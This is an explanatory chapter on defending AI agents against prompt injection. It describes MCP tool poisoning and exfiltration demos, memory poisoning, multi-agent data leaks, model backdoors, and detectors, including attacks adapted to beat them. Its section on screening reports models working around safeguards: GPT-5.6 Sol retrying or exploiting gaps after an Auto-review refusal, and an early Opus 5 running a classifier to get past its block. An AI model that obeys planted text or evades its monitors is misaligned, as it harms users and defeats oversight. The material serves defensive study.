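The shop's developers wrote the description of the refund tool, but the outside firm wrote the one for order lookup. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each server sends its own tool listings to the harness. This arrangement is very common. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's development kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times as many as at the start of the year.

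*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes three risks that follow from this. In the basic attack, which it calls tool poisoning, a server's owner hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. A planted review has no effect until the retrieval system selects it, but a harness typically loads tool descriptions at the start, so a poisoned one can affect every conversation. Many programs show users only the tool's name or a shortened description.

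The description can also change after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. A connector that a company reviewed in January might have a different description by March. Software packages carry a similar risk, but developers commonly lock the version they use. The owner of a remote server can change the description at any time without the customer installing anything.

The third risk, shadowing, is that a tool description from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. All the descriptions are in the same context, and nothing limits each one to its own tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to a trusted email server and to a malicious server whose only tool added numbers. The adding tool's description caused the model to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. In the kettle shop,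 a compromised connector could influence refunds even without access to the payment system.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined these weaknesses. The researchers gave an agent access to a user's WhatsApp messages through one server and connected it to a second server that they controlled. The user approved the second server's only visible offering, a harmless tool that returned a random fact. The next time that server started, it gave the tool a new description, and the agent's program didn't tell the user.

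When the user next asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message, the model changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's message history. The data left through WhatsApp itself and, as with Moltbot and Signal, encryption didn't protect it. The agent never called the random-fact tool, so a log of tool calls would have shown only the trusted WhatsApp server. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped, because the attack relied only on its description.

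The agent asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation box showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the stolen text was outside the visible part of the box. To notice the theft, the user would have needed to know the right number from memory and scroll sideways through what looked like a short greeting.

Two days later, the researchers added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the victim's contacts after reading it. This version took more work, which Invariant Labs suggests may be because models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps as a result of how AI companies train them.

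The demonstrations show that the attack was possible on the products tested, but not how often it would work, because Invariant Labs published no success rates. The company also advertised its own security products on the same pages.

### What the protocol has changed

Login handling in the Model Context Protocol has improved considerably. The March 2025 release notes, published less than two weeks before the demonstration, already listed a framework for authorisation. The June 2025 notes list a new requirement that stops malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for others, along with a page of security advice. The November 2025 notes describe a way for programs to ask for permissions gradually instead of all at once. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 release ties stored credentials to the service that issued them.

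None of these changes would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, in which every login was valid. The July release does specify that a server's list of tools should no longer vary between connections, but a malicious server can ignore that rule or change the list for everyone. The list of changes includes no check on the content of tool descriptions and no requirement to ask the user again when a description changes.

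The March 2025 release also introduced annotations, labels that a server can use to mark a tool as read-only or potentially destructive. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) explained that these labels are only hints, because a malicious server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. They also applied Willison's conditions and concluded that risk depends on the whole session, because users combine tools from several servers. Five proposals for further labels were open at the time. Labels from trusted servers could help a harness detect when a session meets all three conditions, but the maintainers recommend network controls or isolation where a company needs a guarantee.

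The Model Context Protocol's 2026 tools specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, as protection against bad ones. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid developers suggests this protection can be weak. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of participants refused it. Anthropic used the result to promote auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. People may also be less careful in a study than with their own files. Still, the WhatsApp user faced a harder decision than the participants did, because the dangerous part was out of sight.

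### Measured results for poisoned descriptions

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. Each model was run through 11 frameworks, the ready-made code from which developers build a harness, and through OpenAI's plain interface without a framework. Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was always harmless. Most of the 45 attack scenarios placed instructions in a tool's description.

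Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict. The differences between models were enormous:

| Model | Successful attacks, share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
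| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The runs counted as successes varied in how much harm they did. The secret verifiably reached the researchers' collecting server in 255 runs, or 2.8 per cent of the total. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. The remaining 1,371 successes were mostly calls to the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call. The 2.8 per cent figure therefore understates the danger, because a real attacker would already have had whatever those calls contained.

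Anthropic's newer models were safer than its older ones, but attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral's Large 3 as against Large 2. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, which used 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers, more capable models were often easier to exploit. A company choosing a model needs test results for that model, because its age and ability don't reliably indicate how safe it is.

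A model that recognises an attack may still carry it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the instruction as a prompt injection but still made the harmful tool call. A monitor that reads only what the model writes about an attack could therefore wrongly record that the model refused.

The choice of framework mattered less on average. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent, and none deliberately checked descriptions. One of the others, Pydantic AI, did better (16.6 per cent), largely because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the attacks. But the differences between frameworks were large for particular models. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, which is another reason for the shop to test its own product.

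When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate moved by only 0.1 points, although 6.5 per cent of individual results changed. The attacks used or extended published techniques, so the very low rates in the table may not hold for unfamiliar techniques.

Some evidence suggests that models resist poisoned descriptions less well than planted web pages. Zhao and colleagues tested five models without extra defences. The models resisted at least 92.78 per cent of attacks that used planted web and local content, but an average of only 62.10 per cent on MCPTox. The tests used different attacks, which may account for part of the gap, but Invariant Labs also found it harder to make a planted message work than a poisoned description.

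### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain, a popular framework, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. The team behind the protocol's development kit said that reviewing tool calls in the user's program should protect against changed descriptions. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, took a similar view but promised to clarify its documentation.

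Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a server that runs on the company's own computer, because an attacker who can run a malicious program there may not need to manipulate the model. The argument is much weaker for a remote connector like the kettle shop's. A malicious connector would otherwise receive only order lookups, but the poisoned description lets it influence refunds, emails and every other tool in the session.

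Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they referred to another tool by name. Detecting changes is easier than judging content. The shop can save each description when a developer approves it, compare it with what the connector sends each time and, if it has changed, stop using the tool until somebody has read the new version. This would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it wouldn't catch text planted in the connector's results or a description that was already malicious when the developer approved it.

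## What changes when the model acts as an agent

Suppose the shop now has its assistant process the day's returns emails every evening. It looks up each order, checks the courier's notes, refunds the valid claims and writes to the customers. The model and tools haven't changed, but one run may now take hundreds of tool calls, and nobody is waiting for a reply.

### What the loop adds

The agent reads far more text written by strangers. If one item in every 1,000 contains planted instructions, an answer that draws on five review passages has a 0.5 per cent chance of including at least one. An evening run that reads 200 emails and delivery notes has an 18 per cent chance. If the model follows 2 per cent of the planted instructions it reads, an attack succeeds in about 0.01 per cent of answers and 0.4 per cent of evening runs. Over a year of evening runs, the chance of at least one successful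 attack is 77 per cent.

INFUSE found that a model's longer runs were no riskier than its shorter ones. That doesn't contradict the earlier point, because every attacked run in the test already contained planted text.

Earlier results also shape later choices. After each action *A*ₜ, the harness adds the action and its result *R*ₜ to the context *H*ₜ:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = (*H*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

The next action depends on all of *H*ₜ₊₁, so a sentence in the third email can still affect what the agent does with the ninetieth, even if the sentence isn't an instruction. For example, if a stranger falsely writes that the courier has admitted damaging a vanload of kettles, the agent may stop asking later customers for photos. Many harnesses also summarise older parts of a long context to save space, and a summary may keep the claim about the van but drop the fact that it came from a stranger.

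Finally, the agent acts before anyone checks its work. A customer in the chat window can object to an odd reply, but by the time an employee checks the evening run, the agent may have issued 30 refunds. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how personal agents work in the background. A scheduler starts the agent at set times, the harness supplies a standard prompt in place of a user's message, and the user is notified only if the run meets some condition, such as finding an urgent email.

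Agents can also overstep without an attacker. According to Willison, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had come from OpenAI's own evaluation of a new model.

### Browser, coding and office agents

A browser agent reads web pages and operates them by clicking, typing and downloading, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to email and other accounts. Anthropic, which makes one, says browsing is especially risky because any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain planted instructions, and because an attacker who influences the agent can make it act in many ways. With Anthropic's screening switched on, an adaptive attacker still succeeded in 1.4 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5.

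Browser agents also weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995 to prevent one website's code from reading another website's data. A page of kettle reviews can't read the email in the next tab, but an agent can read both on its user's behalf, so text planted in the reviews may get it to copy the email to the review site. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers and found that a planted instruction could make the agent read data from other sites in four of them. It concludes that the policy now depends on the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This is true when the agent can use all of the user's logged-in accounts, but an agent that works in a separate browser with no logins gives an attacker much less to steal.

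A coding agent reads a project's files, bug reports, the documentation for outside packages and the output of every command it runs. It can edit the code and run programs, often with the developer's own permissions. The Hacker News (2026) mentions a flaw in Claude Code that could let a hostile project steal a developer's Anthropic API keys. The damage can also outlast the session. If the agent adds a backdoor to the shop's checkout page and reviewers miss it, the shop will publish it with the rest of the code.

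An agent connected to office accounts reads mail, calendars, shared documents and chats, and may also be able to send, share, reschedule and delete. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider needed only an employee's email address to reach such an assistant.

Some office agents also start by themselves. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that eligible users can create tasks that run when a supported app receives a matching event. If the event is an incoming email, as in the shop's support inbox, the sender controls when the agent runs and part of what it reads.

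### A public competition to hijack agents

Dziemian and colleagues measured how well these kinds of agents withstand human attackers. They ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, supported by several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tool use, 15 involved coding and eight involved computer use, where the agent works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

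Each scenario started partway through an ordinary task. The participant could write text in one place that an attacker might plausibly control, such as a product review, a code comment or a web advertisement. The agent then continued the task, making as many tool calls as it needed. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real job. In one scenario, the user asked for any urgent emails, and the attacker's goal was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

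Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8 per cent), followed by computer use (3.1 per cent) and coding (2.5 per cent). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

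Despite the low rate, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, which exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2 per cent of all attempts, or 12.8 per cent of the roughly 67,600 that participants submitted for judging. Participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it.

#### Why the attack usually had to stay hidden

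In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. A program checked for the action, and a language model judged the agent's final reply. Both checks applied in 32 scenarios, only the program in seven and only the language model in two. Dziemian and colleagues added the second check because users tend to read only the final reply. A list of tool calls is often available, but it is usually too long to inspect properly.

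This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, and about 53 per cent of those cases also passed the judge, which gives the published 8.5 per cent. For Opus 4.5, only about 24 per cent passed the judge, so its rate of harmful action was roughly 2 per cent, four times the published figure. The higher rates matter more for the shop's evening run, because no user is present and an attacker doesn't need to hide anything.

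#### How the competition differs from real attacks

Dziemian and colleagues call their setting more permissive than real conditions. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and see which tools the agent had already used, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger who emails the kettle shop would have to find all of this out first. The researchers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

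Calling these rates an "upper bound" is too strong in one respect, because they average over all participants, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results. A company that attracts one of them may face a higher rate. The agents also had only one turn, which ruled out attacks that build up over several messages. Most of the models ran with thinking turned off, although customers often leave it on. When the researchers replayed a set of successful attacks, 35 per cent worked on Kimi K2 with thinking off and 30 per cent with it on.

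The replay used 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models in the competition, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A shop that uses a less resistant model can therefore be vulnerable to an attack developed against a different product.

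### Memory, configuration files and skills

Text that an attacker plants in an ordinary conversation has no effect after the conversation ends, but if the agent can save information for later, the text may affect every session that follows.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, keeps its long-term information in ordinary text files, including a user profile, a description of the agent's persona, standing instructions and dated notes. The harness loads some of these files into the context for each task, and the agent can edit them while it works. Something the agent reads during one task can therefore change the context it gets in later tasks. If a malicious email leads the agent to write a note, deleting the email leaves the note in place, and the note may not record where its content came from.

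Zhang and colleagues tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in an agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory without giving the user any sign of it, and then behaved differently because of that memory in a later session. The simulated attacker sent one email, received no feedback and did not know which model the victim used. The researchers delivered each email through a real mail server to an inbox that also contained harmless messages.

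The attack, called MemGhost, succeeded in 87.5 per cent of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Code software with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other personal agents, on a memory system that uses a database instead of files, and against several types of defence.

These rates are far higher than those in the competition, but the two tests measured different things. The competition averaged over every attempt, including beginners' first tries, while Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write these emails. They also assumed that users don't inspect the agent's memory, which seems realistic for most people.

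A personal agent's job includes remembering facts from emails. When a customer emails the shop a new delivery address, a good assistant saves it. A false address from an impostor looks the same, so the model can't reliably tell from the text which is real. The shop could have the harness record the source of every note and require the customer to log in before an address takes effect.

Configuration files influence an agent more than remembered facts do because they tell it how to behave. OpenClaw reads its background tasks from such a file, so an attacker who adds a line to it could make the agent repeat a harmful action at regular intervals. Coding agents commonly load an instruction file from the project's folder, which lets anyone who can change the project influence the agent of every programmer who opens it.

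Skills are packaged instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of work. Users often download them from public registries. In February 2026, researchers from the security company Quantstamp and three universities published a study of nearly 100,000 skills from two registries. They confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 640, according to the blog hackernoobtips. At that rate, someone who installed ten skills at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious skill. The real risk could be higher if the researchers missed some, or lower if users mostly choose well-known skills. An attacker also doesn't need clever wording to get an agent to follow a malicious skill, because agents are meant to follow the skills that users install.

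### Spread from one agent to another

Companies often divide work among several agents. In the orchestrator design, a central agent splits up the user's request, sends the parts to specialist agents and combines their answers. The specialists don't know about each other, but this may not limit the damage any one of them can do.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated company's staff records. One specialist agent looked up records in a database, and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one that contained employees' Social Security numbers. The database agent couldn't open the private table for a user without permission to see it, so an attacker couldn't get the numbers by asking the system directly.

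The attacker instead planted text in the public table and waited for somebody with permission to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. When the attack succeeded, it spread in three steps:

1. The database agent read the planted text and retrieved the private numbers, which this user was allowed to see.
2. Its answer passed the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a request to email them.
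3. The orchestrator gave the job to the email agent, which sent them to the attacker.

The access control worked as designed throughout. The email agent never read the planted text itself and received what looked like a normal assignment from the orchestrator.

Naik and colleagues tried ten attacks on five models, with five harmless questions and three sizes of database. Each attack had one version for an attacker who knew the database's structure and one for an attacker who didn't. They repeated every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. The table gives the average number of questions per successful theft when the attacker did not know the structure.

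| Model used for all agents | Small database | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | No thefts | No thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts | No thefts |

Knowing the structure helped the attacker only a little. It led to the only theft from o4-mini, one success in 500 runs on the small database. Naik and colleagues warn that even this rate could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. That assumes people with access to the private table ask 100 questions a day that bring up the planted text, so a leak would take longer at most companies.

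The attacks were also noticeable. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92 per cent of the harmless questions correctly without an attack, but only 62 to 78 per cent with one. An employee who asks about a colleague's department and gets a strange answer might report it, but the data may already have leaked by then.

The most useful experiment mixed two models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the specialists, the attacker needed only 6 to 16 questions per theft. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction, so it no longer looked suspicious when it reached Sonnet 4. With the roles swapped, no attack succeeded in four of the six test settings, and the other two took 84 and 250 questions. These results suggest that the agent that reads outside text needs the more resistant model, even if a company could save money by using its best model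 for planning and cheap ones for reading.

Resistance also depended on which harmful action the attacker wanted. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the numbers in the tests where it ran every agent. In a simpler system without an email agent, the attacker's goal was to copy the numbers into the public table, and the model did this about once in 78 questions on the small database and once in 450 or more on the larger ones. All five models date from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products, but a newer model could also refuse one harmful action and carry out another.

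### The July 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, four research teams published weaknesses in AI agents within about ten days, including the memory attack by Zhang and colleagues. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents all four as the same flaw because each exploits an agent that has access to private accounts and the power to act. That fairly describes why they are dangerous, but they need different fixes. In the memory attack, the model itself makes the mistake by saving a stranger's claim without mentioning it, which a better model might not do.

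#### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Manifold Security found a weakness in the ordinary software of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A click on Claude's website can start these tasks, but the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click. Another extension with access to that website could therefore forge one.

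By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had let Claude act without asking, the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the mode that skips approval. The attacker first had to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, and could choose only from the nine tasks. The fault was in code that runs before any model is involved, so the flaw worked the same way with three Claude models, and training a model to resist prompt injection would not fix it.

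Manifold also found that a setting in the side panel's URL could make the extension start with its approval step switched off. Outsiders could not change that setting directly, but another bug might let them.

According to The Hacker News, Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. Anthropic said an earlier report already covered the forged click. That report concerned ClaudeBleed, a flaw that the security company LayerX found in April, and Anthropic said it "remains open pending a complete fix". ClaudeBleed had let other extensions send Claude any text they liked, and the limit of nine tasks was part of Anthropic's response. Anthropic closed the second report because only the extension itself uses the setting, for tasks that the user has already told it to run unattended.

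The Hacker News found both problems still present in the 7 July version, and Anthropic had released no fix by 14 July. The company's answer on the approval setting is reasonable, since nobody had shown a way to reach it from outside. Its delay in fixing the forged click problem is harder to defend, because Manifold says one line of code would reject forged clicks.

Other browsers have similar problems. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

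#### A cheap way to poison a model

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned one in about an hour for less than $100. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security company Semgrep, and reports that the attack leaves almost no trace.

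Poisoning means changing a model through its training so that it misbehaves in ways its users don't expect. If the model misbehaves only in certain circumstances, the flaw is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests will probably miss it. The misbehaviour comes from tampering with the model rather than from the model trusting the wrong source. The attacker doesn't have to plant anything in the emails or web pages the agent reads, so screening them won't necessarily help.

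The danger is greater for agents than for chatbots because an agent can act on the model's output. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article from November, describes how poisoned training data and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. No single vendor can fix this, because the original developer can't recall altered copies that other people have published. Companies should download models from the original developer and check that the files match those the developer released.

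#### Connectors that change after approval

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports on the connectors that link the two assistants to outside services. The security company tracked 2,517 of them from mid-May to the end of June and found changes in 931, or 37 per cent. The changes included:

- 1,686 new tools
- 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions
- 283 connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context
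- 21 read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete content

The nine minutes in the title is an average across all the connectors, and nearly two-thirds of them did not change. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for such changes, reports no attacks and includes no response from OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the changes were probably routine product updates, but they still show how common the conditions for a rug pull are, since PromptArmor found that users rarely receive a notice or a new request for consent.

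The weakness in this case is an approval process that checks a connector only once. Neither the model nor the connector has to malfunction, because the agent is only using the tools it has. At the start of the study, Dropbox's connector had eight tools, none of which carried a warning that it could delete or overwrite files. By the end, it had 24 tools, four of which carried that warning.

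## How far training and screening reduce attacks

An AI company can train its model to give little authority to text from strangers. The shop can mark that text as outside content, and either company can run detectors that check what the model reads and what it tries to do. These defences all make attacks succeed less often, but how much they help depends on the attacker. Honest tests of the same model can therefore seem to contradict each other when they use different attackers.

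### Ranking instructions by source

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. OpenAI trains its models to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to behave in ways that earn a reward. In one type of exercise, the developer's message contains a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker tries to make the model break the rule by writing a lower-ranked message. If the PIN appears in the output, the model loses its reward.

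The ranking helps only if the model can tell where a piece of text came from. Ye and colleagues found that a model may judge this by the text's style instead of its label. The ranking also helps only if the text conflicts with something ranked above it. A stranger's false claim that the courier damaged a vanload of kettles contains no instruction, so the model has no conflict to resolve.

Sometimes the user wants the model to follow outside text. If an employee tells the assistant to follow whatever instructions are in a supplier's email, the model has to infer which ones the employee had in mind, and no fixed ranking of instruction sources can determine that.

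The training examples are another weakness. Wallace and colleagues point out that existing collections of attacks are small, so a model can learn to resist the patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

### Marking outside content as data

A label on a whole tool result is often too coarse. When the shop's assistant searches the reviews, the result contains the shop's product names and strangers' opinions, all labelled "tool". The harness can separate them by putting a line before and after each review and explaining in the system prompt that everything in between is data. It can also repeat a mark throughout the review, so that the model still sees it in the middle of a long text. If the harness chooses a new random mark for each request, a reviewer can't know it in advance.

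Marking has an advantage over detection because the harness doesn't have to identify suspicious reviews. It marks all text from the review database, whether harmless or malicious. The method also adds little expense and works with a rented model. In INFUSE, labels and a warning cut the attack success rate by more than half.

The model can still ignore a mark, and marks can disappear as text moves through a system. For example, if the assistant summarises a marked review in a customer note, the note has no mark. The harness can prevent this by marking everything the model writes after reading outside text, but in a long agent run nearly everything soon ends up marked, so the marks give the model little useful information.

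### Screening inputs and actions

Probes screen what the model reads, while an action classifier checks each tool call before it runs and blocks those that seem dangerous. Anthropic combines the two in auto mode, the agent setting described earlier.

Each detector misses things the other may catch. A probe may miss an instruction worded like an ordinary business request, but the classifier can still flag the resulting tool call if it would send customer records to a stranger. The classifier is more likely to miss a call that looks routine, such as a £40 refund on a £40 kettle.

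Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. But if they tend to miss the same attacks, up to 10 per cent get through. The two layers inspect different things, which makes shared misses less likely but doesn't rule them out. EchoLeak, for example, got past three different safeguards.

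False alarms limit how strict a probe can be. Suppose one in 10,000 items the shop's agent reads contains planted instructions, and a probe catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless items. In 10,000 items, it will raise about 50 false alarms and one real one. An evening run of 200 items will produce about one false alarm a night and a real one roughly every seven weeks. An employee who checks these alarms will probably stop reading them carefully long before the first real one arrives. If the probe instead discards flagged emails automatically, about one customer a night with a genuine complaint will get no reply.

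Companies also screen for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor a model while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and systems that look for patterns across several conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also block some legitimate users, so OpenAI lets people retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

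An agent may try to get around a detector without any attacker telling it to. In Codex, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands and can refuse them. OpenAI tested what its models did immediately after a refusal. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3 per cent, it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, did not try to get around a refusal in the test.

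Anthropic found a similar case while monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5. A classifier had wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of the model. The model ran the classifier itself, found what had triggered the block and worked around it. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. Still, a company should keep its detectors where the agent can't run or edit them.

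### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a new defence with a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, argues that this is the wrong test because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell AI models, co-wrote the paper.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, including special prompts, extra training and filters, using automated search and human attackers, both adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. An earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*,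 had a similar result for indirect injection alone. It bypassed all eight defences it tested, with success rates above 50 per cent.

The two papers show that a near-zero result from a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. The rates they report don't predict what will happen to the kettle shop, because the researchers had far more computing power and attempts than a stranger who posts a review. But an attacker who defeats a popular defence once can reuse the attack on every company that relies on it.

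OpenAI's test results illustrate the problem with fixed lists of attacks. On its older test, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 per cent of attacks through connected services and GPT-5.5 resisted 100.0 per cent. But in the Gray Swan benchmark discussed earlier, attackers who had up to 15 attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time. OpenAI has since retired the older test because recent models score too well on it.

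Feedback also helps attackers. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacking model that made separate attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of attempts, the model that saw the results succeeded in more test cases, especially when that number was large.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models so that they could learn from the attacks. Nasr, the first author of the paper on adaptive attacks, is also one of GPT-Red's authors. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it sells.

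#### How the training works

The attacking model started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it at the same time as a group of defending models, a method called self-play. Each round has five main steps:

1. The software picks a task for the defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, such as an email body or part of a web page, and a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
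2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The software inserts a valid attack into the defender's task, and the defender continues from that point.
5. Both models receive their rewards, and training adjusts both.

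The attacker earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender has to ignore the attack and finish the user's original task. If it didn't have to finish the task, it could earn the full reward by refusing to do anything.

For jailbreaks, a scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

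The validity checks matter because a model in training will exploit any mistake in the rules. If GPT-Red could rewrite the search tool or the user's settings, it could win easily without learning anything about realistic attacks. OpenAI therefore let it change only one tool result or a few unprotected files. Some exercises also limited the attack's length or required it to match the tool's normal format. Ordinary code and language models enforced these limits. In the jailbreak exercises, the checks also rejected conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and requests that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for it in another form.

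Early experiments with a single defender went badly because the attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks. When there were several defenders with different weaknesses, the attacker learned to look for each one's weakness. Training only the attacker also gave worse results, because it mainly learned to beat the defender it had practised on.

OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. A business such as a kettle shop couldn't do anything similar, but it doesn't need to, because it benefits when it rents a model trained this way.

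#### Comparison with human attackers

OpenAI tested its attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in recreated scenarios from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers.

Much of that gap may come from being able to practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better once it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

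In a second comparison, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same chance to practise. Both attacked a Codex agent running on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones.

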